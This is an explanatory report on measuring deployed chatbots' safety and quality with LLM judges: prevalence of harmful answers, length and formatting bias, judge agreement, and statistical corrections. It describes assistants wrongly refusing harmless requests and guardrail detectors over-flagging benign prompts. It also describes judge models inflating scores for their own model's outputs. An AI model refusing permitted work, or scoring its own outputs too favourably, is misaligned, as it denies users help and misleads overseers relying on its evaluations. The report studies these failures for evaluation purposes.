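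OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its guides by 65% for psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without the original failure rates, these percentages don't show how many poor replies remained. Because live cases were rare, OpenAI tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The model's replies were compliant in 91% of them, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the other 9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

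Larger samples wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because experts disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whose labels OpenAI uses.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new prevalence figures, but later research by OpenAI staff measured harmful answers directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took uniform random samples of ChatGPT traffic and had GPT-5 grade the last answer in each conversation. The table shows some of their rates for GPT-5.4.

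| Category | Flagged answers per 100,000 | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 900 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 3,100 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 6,300 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 19,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 |

At the self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, even a sample of 700,000 answers would contain only about 26 cases, with a margin of error of nearly 40% of the rate. The grader must have wrongly flagged less than 0.01% of harmless answers as self-harm, because a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have pushed the measured rate to at least 10 per 100,000. Some of the flagged cases could still be false alarms, and the grader may have missed others.

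The samples left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, the true rates could be higher. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest stratified sampling for failures this rare.

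### Wrongful refusals

Suppose a customer asks, "What will kill the limescale in my kettle?" and the assistant replies that it can't help with killing. The reply breaks none of Google's six policies, so it gets a perfect safety score, as would an assistant that refused every request. Companies therefore need to measure *wrongful refusals*, in which the assistant turns down a harmless request on safety grounds.

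This requires judging whether the request was harmless and whether the assistant refused it. WildGuard can do both, because it labels harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals separately. The shop would have to define refusal carefully, though, because "We can't take the kettle back" turns the customer down but is the correct answer under the returns policy and has nothing to do with safety.

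Wrongful refusals are often easier to count than harmful answers. If the assistant wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests, the daily sample of 1,000 would contain about ten cases, enough to estimate the rate roughly. The shop should report this rate next to the safety score, since a stricter prompt can improve the safety score while causing more wrongful refusals.

Detectors, like assistants, can mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. *Exstill* reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 90.5% of OR-Bench hard-1k, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6%. If the shop used that gpt-oss-safeguard model as a guardrail, it might block many innocent questions about knives or drain cleaner. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of safety detectors on several kinds of media, warns that a detector can get a high safety score by flagging too much.

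### Harm across a whole conversation

Some harm is visible only in context. Suppose a customer mentions in his second message that his ex-partner has moved and won't tell him where. In his ninth message, he asks the assistant to confirm the delivery address on an order from their old joint account. A judge given only the ninth exchange would find an ordinary delivery question and a polite, accurate answer, and would miss that the answer could reveal where the ex-partner now lives.

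Google Cloud's metrics for whole conversations cover quality, tasks and tool use, but its safety metric takes a prompt and a response. The shop could write a custom judge that reads the full conversation and checks whether any answer became harmful in light of earlier messages. It should report the result as a share of conversations, which isn't directly comparable with a share of answers. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, independently of the others, about one in 1,000 ten-answer conversations would contain a harmful answer, a rate about ten times higher for the same assistant.

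Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy affects wrongful refusals as well as safety, because an inaccurate note could make a harmless request look dangerous.

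OpenAI tested its changes on simulated high-risk conversations. Safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. To check for side effects, it also compared replies in ordinary chats with and without the summaries, and users showed no meaningful preference.

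## How are style and length monitored, and how do they affect other scores?

Code can measure much of an answer's style by counting words, tokens, headings, bold text and list items. It can also catch repetition. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), for example, flags an answer when more than 10% of its three-word sequences are repeats. Tokens determine the bill, but models from different companies split text into tokens differently, so word or character counts are better for comparing the length of their answers.

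Code can estimate reading level too. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives the US school grade a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The curt reply to the kettle customer scores at about grade 4, and the false 60-day reply at about grade 3. The formula uses only word and sentence length, so a false answer can get an excellent score.

A judge has to assess tone, fit with a brand's voice and padding. "Friendly" is too vague a criterion for a brand's voice, because the cheerfulness of "Yes, you can!" suits good news but would grate in a refusal. The shop could write narrower criteria, such as "expresses regret when refusing a return", and give the judge a few approved replies as examples.

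The judge checks for padding, meaning words that add nothing. The conciseness rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) marks answers down for repetition and filler. A verbosity rubric in *SAGE* (2025) instead gives its highest rating to any very long answer, even if the length comes from "rich and insightful detail". The shop can already count words with code, so its judge should look only for padding. The judge also needs the shop's instructions, or it may treat the required offer of a colleague as filler.

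### A target range for each kind of request

The right length depends on the question. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues wrote 304 prompts that need only a short answer, along with the shortest sufficient answer to each (*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026). They counted how many characters 76 models used beyond that answer. The table shows the median excess for two of the models.

| Model | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One-line code | Average |
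|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |

GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 have similar average verbosity, but GPT-4.1 mini writes too much around a line of code and GPT-5.2 writes too much when the request is unclear, so a single verbosity figure would hide the difference.

The benchmark counts an answer shorter than the sufficient one as having zero excess, so it can't detect answers that are too short, which users do complain about. Chen and colleagues used software to analyse feedback from 1,396 people who had rated chatbot answers in late 2023, and it found that 24% asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones. The typical answer then had only 57 words, so the balance may be different now. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that no one way of communicating came out best in most of the studies it reviews. The right choice depended on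 the task, the circumstances and what the user already knew.

The shop therefore needs a range for each type of question. It might allow 5 to 25 words for opening hours and 20 to 60 for a late return. If a customer asks for every step of the returns process, the reply might need 80 to 150 words, which would require an exception to the 60-word limit. The shop can reasonably base these ranges on replies that staff have already approved.

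The shop should chart the shares of answers below and above their range, because an average can hide both problems. If half the replies to late-return questions had 15 words and half had 75, the mean of 45 would be within the range even though every reply was outside it. Averaging judges' ratings can hide the same split. One judge prompt in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (far too terse) to 4 (excessively long), with 2 as the right amount, so equal numbers of 0s and 4s would average 2.

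Setting a length target in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will meet it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when four models were asked for news summaries of a given length, 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. A strict length limit can also make the answers worse, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026.

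### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length also affects other scores, because judges have often preferred longer answers. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change this score. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against its own standard answers. Prompting it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

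Their correction uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The method works as follows:

1. The *model* term represents how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, apart from the other two terms.
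2. The *length* term is φ × tanh(*d*/*s*). Here *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.
3. The *instruction* term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.
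4. The software fits the terms to the judge's verdicts.
5. It then sets the length term to zero, recalculates the chance of winning on each instruction and averages the results.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and the other two terms are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives it a 65% chance of winning. An answer two standard deviations longer has a 68% chance. Without the length term, both have a 50% chance.

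After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, then made a similar correction to the Arena's votes by adding answer length, headings, bold text and lists to its regression.

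The shop's judge scores one answer at a time, with no baseline to compare it with. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) adapts the method to single scores by fitting a regression with length as one of the variables. For the shop, this could be

score = *a* + *b* × (1 for the new version, 0 for the old) + *c* × length

where *b* is the difference between the two versions at equal length.

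### Do newer judges still prefer longer answers?

Length and formatting affect the scores that some judge models give. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs had the same content with and without Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. The table shows how often each judge preferred the padded or Markdown answer minus how often it preferred the other, in percentage points. An unbiased judge would score about zero.

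| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, but the 12-point difference amounts to only six verdicts out of 50 pairs. All five judges could recognise useful detail. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

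Four of the five judges chose Markdown more often than people did. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Such a preference could mislead the shop if its chat window can't display Markdown, because customers would see stray asterisks in the answers the judge rated highest. The shop can avoid the problem by using code to remove the formatting before the judge reads an answer, and by counting the symbols separately.

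The effect of length is harder to remove. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt that warns the judge about its tendency to favour longer answers. But none of the strategies Soumik tested, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, consistently reduced this preference across models. Zarei and colleagues changed the answers instead. Their four judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. The figure fell to 57% after the models redrafted each summary until it met a fixed word count.

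Judges that have a reference answer or detailed criteria seem to be less affected by length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 exam questions, then grade their own and each other's answers against a rubric that usually included the official answer. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long, but the average scores were almost the same (0.875 for Claude and 0.868 for GPT). This isn't conclusive, because Claude's answers could have had weaker content and gained points for their length, and no person marked them. Other tests of judges had similar results. *DEER* (2025) found almost no relationship between length and score in 800 research reports. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as smaller models without scoring higher.

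Some scoring models now penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score another model's answers during training, on pairs of maths solutions. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one, by 7 to 25 percentage points. The fifth showed the opposite pattern, choosing the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise.

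The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge, so the shop has to test its own judge. Neither Soumik nor Zarei and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge behind most of Google's ready-made metrics. A static rubric based on a general impression of quality is probably more vulnerable to the bias than a list of specific criteria.

### When replies grow by 40%

Suppose the shop switches its assistant to a new model on Monday night. The average length of the sampled replies rises 40%, from 35 words on Monday to 49 on Tuesday. The share that the judge passes on quality rises from 86.0% to 89.7%, which is more than sampling error would usually explain. Before concluding that quality has improved, the shop sorts both days' replies into bands by length.

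| Length of reply | Monday's replies | Passed | Tuesday's replies | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 words | 400 | 80% | 100 | 78% |
| 30 to 44 words | 400 | 88% | 150 | 86% |
| 45 to 60 words | 200 | 94% | 750 | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 86.0% | 1,000 | 89.7% |

The pass rate fell by two points in every band. The overall rate rose only because three-quarters of Tuesday's replies were in the longest band, where the judge passes the most. To compare the days fairly, the shop can apply Tuesday's pass rates to Monday's mix of lengths:

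0.4 × 78% + 0.4 × 86% + 0.2 × 92% = 84.0%

This is two points below Monday's rate. Tuesday had only 100 short replies, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that replies of a given length have improved.

The bands don't show why the judge passes more of the long replies. It may favor extra words, or the long replies may be more complete. The bands may also contain different questions on the two days, since the replies that stayed short on Tuesday were probably answers to the easiest ones. The shop can test the judge by padding 100 of Monday's replies with 40% more words but no new information, then scoring both versions. If the padded replies pass more often, the judge is biased toward length. Staff could also compare the old and new models' replies to the same questions.

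### When the extra words are useful

The correct reply to the kettle customer has 32 words and the curt one has 14. Most of the extra words are the apology and the offer to involve a colleague, both of which the shop wants. Removing the whole effect of length from the quality score would also remove some of the credit the reply earns for them.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found this kind of over-correction in AlpacaEval. They prompted GPT-4 to write in different ways and compared the win rates given by people, the original judge and the length-controlled score.

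| GPT-4's instructions | People | Judge | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved the score further from people's preferences in both cases. Hu and colleagues had more success when they grouped answers into 200-word bands and compared each answer with a baseline answer from the same band. The judge's win rates were then within about one point of people's.

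But people may overvalue length too. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, an answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, even after they accounted for which model wrote it. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human graders' scores on one set of essays correlated more strongly with length than the model's did. Yet in a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to scan the longer answers for relevant information than to read them in full.

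A compromise is to remove only the part of the length effect that the judge has and people don't. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes measuring this by subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each answer and fitting a regression of the difference on length. The shop's staff could score 200 replies to do this. If, on a five-point scale, the judge's score rose by 0.1 points more than theirs for every ten extra words, the 14 extra words on Tuesday would account for 0.14 points of any increase, and the shop could subtract that amount. Staff should score against the shop's written criteria rather than a general impression, because the correction won't remove any preference for long replies that they share with the judge.

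## How often is the judge wrong, and can the score be corrected?

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's can reveal much more than a preference for length. Suppose the shop's staff label a sample of replies as good or bad and find that the judge passes 95% of the good ones (its *sensitivity*) and fails 70% of the bad ones (its *specificity*). On a day when 900 of the 1,000 sampled answers are good, its verdicts would look like this:

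| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Judge fails | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with staff on 925 answers, or 92.5%. But it misses 30 of the 100 bad answers, and 45 of the 115 answers it marks as bad are good. As in the earlier tests of judges, raw agreement is high mainly because most answers are good.

### Agreement beyond chance

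Researchers often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the shop, chance agreement is 0.885 × 0.9 + 0.115 × 0.1 = 80.8%, so kappa is 0.61.

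Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. With three equally likely verdicts, correcting 85% for chance alone would give about 0.78. Kappa is also lower because it includes the pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out.

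A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the share of answers that are bad. If 98% of the shop's answers were good, the same judge would agree with staff 94.5% of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.32. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which stays the same whatever share of answers is bad. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable answers, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B was more accurate overall (90% against 85%), but judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

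### Judges and people, by dimension

A judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so the most useful studies measure both kinds of agreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge compared each answer with a summary of the expected one. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a judge and six people decide whether responses broke a stated rule, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared ratings of how unsafe 80 examples were. Microsoft compared seven experts with several of Foundry's evaluators, including one that checks whether an agent understood and met the user's request.

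| What the judge assessed | Source | Measure | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with an expected answer | *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Kappa | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| Breach of a stated rule | *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Severity of unsafe responses | *Chain of Risk* | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Meeting the user's request | Microsoft | Raw agreement | 76% | 89–93% |

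Judges' ratings are close to people's when the criterion is specific, and closest when the judge has an expected answer to compare with, which a live monitor lacks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a policy assistant for students, is closer to the shop's situation. Its judge, GPT-5.4, had the same retrieved text as the assistant and rated answers from 0 to 2. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for grounding and 0.14 for correctness. The average grounding scores were still almost the same, 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from people, because the errors largely cancelled out, as they did for one of the FACTS judges.

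Agreement is also weaker on tone. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested models' replies to users with delusions, three judges agreed well with people on safety (0.74 to 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) but less on empathy (0.17 to 0.57). However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges tended to agree with each other about visible features, such as whether a reply was a refusal, but much less about whether it was safe or culturally sensitive.

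Newer models are much better judges of objective questions. On JudgeBench, where each pair has a correct choice, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where people chose the answer they preferred, the same three models scored between 0.45 and 0.49. The more recent *DailySafe* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's verdicts on 300 conversations 89.7% of the time for safety and 88.0% for helpfulness, but it gives only raw agreement, not kappa.

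Some disagreement comes from unclear categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users challenge them. When two people agreed on a label, the judge matched it 84% to 96% of the time on most questions, but only 45% on a question with four options. Merging the four options into two raised that figure to 85%.

Rewriting a judge's prompt can help too. When Microsoft revised the evaluator that checks whether the user's request was met, its agreement with experts rose from 66% to 76%. Its precision rose from 62% to 91%, but its recall (sensitivity) fell from 83% to 62%. The shop would have to measure both kinds of error again after a revision like this.

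### One hundred runs on the same answer

Microsoft also had five models score one answer 100 times each, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. GPT-4.1 gave it a 3 on 40 runs and a 4 on 60. All five models' scores varied, but none fell below 3, so the answer would have passed every time with a pass mark of 3.

This kind of noise mostly averages out over many answers. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, but each model's average varied by less than 0.2 percentage points. The shop should rerun the judge before acting on a single flagged reply, but it hardly needs to rerun it for a daily pass rate.

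Repeated runs don't remove a consistent error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that individual judges were consistently too strict or too lenient, so averaging more runs made their scores more precise but didn't correct them. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen 3 8B. It almost always gave the same verdict when rerun, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. The shop's judge scores one answer at a time, so it can't have this position bias, but it could be just as consistently lenient about unsupported promises.

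### Do judges favour their own model's answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own model's answers too highly. Comparing scores can't prove it, because the judge's model may have written the better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also miss the mistake in another model's answer. The paper proposes checking whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of a similarly capable model.

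Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided part of the problem by using yes-or-no criteria that code could check. They had 12 models judge their own and one another's outputs, and counted how often each judge passed a criterion that the output had failed. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The bias remained when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group. On IFEval's instructions, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

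Judges can inflate their own scores substantially. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100 and GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 too many, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The Llama judges did not favor themselves. These figures use a majority vote of five models as the correct answer, so they are less certain than the results that code could check.

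Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer may not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doing so removed only about 8% of the bias in scores for medical answers, which suggests that judges favour familiar-looking text rather than a name. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges scored anonymous selections instead of written answers. Scores did change when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own or another's, whether or not the label was true. A selection probably has less style to recognise, which would explain the different results.

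The shop's main risk comes when it changes models. If a Gemini judge scores the assistant and the shop moves the assistant to Gemini, the pass rate may rise even if the answers are no better. A judge from a different company reduces this risk, but the shop still needs to measure that judge's errors.

### Correcting the pass rate

If *t* is the true share of good answers, *q1* the judge's sensitivity and *q0* its specificity, the judge passes a share *q1* of the good answers and a share 1 − *q0* of the bad ones:

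observed = t × q1 + (1 − t) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms with *t* gives

observed = (1 − q0) + t × (q0 + q1 − 1)

and solving for *t* gives the correction:

t = (observed + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. It works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning *q0* + *q1* is greater than 1.

With the shop's judge (*q1* = 0.95, *q0* = 0.70), a true rate of 90% produces a score of 88.5%, and a true rate of 80% produces a score of 82%. A real fall of 10 points therefore appears on the chart as 6.5. Collot and colleagues point out that a judge always shrinks differences by the factor *q0* + *q1* − 1, here 0.65. The raw score is too low when the true rate is above about 86% and too high when it is below. At 86%, the judge passes about as many bad answers as it fails good ones.

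The raw score should also stay between 30% (if every answer is bad) and 95% (if every answer is good). If the shop saw 96%, the formula would give 101.5%. That could be a chance result from one day's sample, or the shop's estimates of the judge's errors could be wrong.

### The margin of error after correction

The shop only knows *q1* and *q0* from a limited number of human labels, which researchers call a *calibration set*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, which would widen it slightly, the margin is

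margin = 1.96 × √( observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − t)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

where *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m1* and *m0* are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. The three terms inside the root are the uncertainty in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity.

Suppose the judge passes 88.5% of 1,000 answers, and the shop has labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones. The corrected rate is 90%, plus or minus 6.8 points. The raw score's margin is only two points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, which used a slightly weaker judge, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

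Most of the shop's uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because most of its answers are good. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the shop would label about 150 good answers and 50 bad ones, which would reduce the margin to 6.0 points.

At a true rate of 90%, staff would have to read about 500 random replies to find 50 bad ones. They could instead label 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, but they would then have to weight each label by the number of answers it represents, as in any stratified sample. Without the weights, the verdicts in the first table would give the shop a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 95%, almost the reverse of the true values.

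The shop could also ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. If staff labelled 200 random answers and passed 90% of them, the margin would be 4.2 points, smaller than with the correction. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone did better than all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for its corrected scores to do better than human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge would need to be right about 93% of the time on both good and bad answers to do better than human labels alone at a 90% pass rate.

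The shop can reuse a calibration set. Monday's human labels can't give a pass rate for Thursday, but the shop can use them to estimate the judge's error rates and correct Thursday's score, as long as those rates haven't changed.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many judge scores without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Staff label a random sample of the day's answers, and the judge scores both those and a larger sample. The estimate is

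estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge passes 88.5% of the large sample and 87.5% of the 200 labelled answers, while staff pass 90% of those 200. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is 2.5 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 88.5 + 2.5 = 91%.

A newer version, PPI++, relies on the judge only as much as it deserves. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

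estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. For the shop's judge, the best weight is about 0.48, so the estimate would be 90.5%. The table compares the methods for a true rate of 90%, 1,000 judge scores and a separate set of 200 human labels.

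| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, 100 good and 100 bad answers | ±6.8 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 points |

PPI++ makes the 200 labels as useful as about 290 would be without a judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it scores.

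Old labels are a bigger problem for prediction-powered inference than for the correction formula. Suppose the shop learns on a day with a 90% true rate that it should add 1.5 points to the judge's score. If the true rate later falls to 80%, the judge's score is 82%, and the shop reports 83.5% because it still adds 1.5 points. The correction formula would still give 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of good answers differed between the labelled and unlabelled data.

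### Why a new model needs new labels

The correction formula depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes with every model's answers. Fiedler tested this by having two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and were especially bad at spotting Gemma's wrong answers.

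| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction made the error worse. Dividing by *q0* + *q1* − 1 magnifies any mistake in the error rates, and this divisor was small because the judges were weak. PPI++ picked the right model but greatly overstated its lead. In maths, the difference between the judges' error rates for the two models could have been chance, yet the correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. The models were small and the questions difficult, so the errors may be smaller for a shop's support replies, but the same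 thing can happen after any product update.

Suppose the shop installs a new model whose mistakes are harder to notice, and the judge's specificity falls from 70% to 50%. If the true pass rate drops from 90% to 88%, the raw score rises from 88.5% to 89.6%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 91.7%, so the shop would report an improvement even though the answers got worse.

After an update, the shop should therefore label new answers before it trusts the raw or corrected score. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 bad answers, which would leave a margin of error of at least about 20 points either way on specificity. Those labels are better used for PPI++ because it doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity. Once the shop has enough bad answers from the new model, it can compare the judge's error rates before and after the update and decide whether to go back to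 the formula. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with their margins of error, alongside any corrected score.

### Panels of judges

A company can also have several models judge each answer and take a majority vote. If their mistakes were independent, nine fairly good judges would almost always reach the right verdict together. But models often make the same mistakes. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

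effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much like a grounding check. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were worth nearly 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The test included many sentences that people disagreed about, so accuracy would be higher on clearer cases.

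Other panels have done better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product details for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from another company helps more than adding a new prompt. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

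A panel's accuracy also depends on how it combines its judges' scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Who Judges the Judge?*, 2025) trained software to predict which of ten judges would be reliable for each answer, and gave those judges more weight. On grounding, the weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. The method needs human labels for training, and it was less reliable on long answers.

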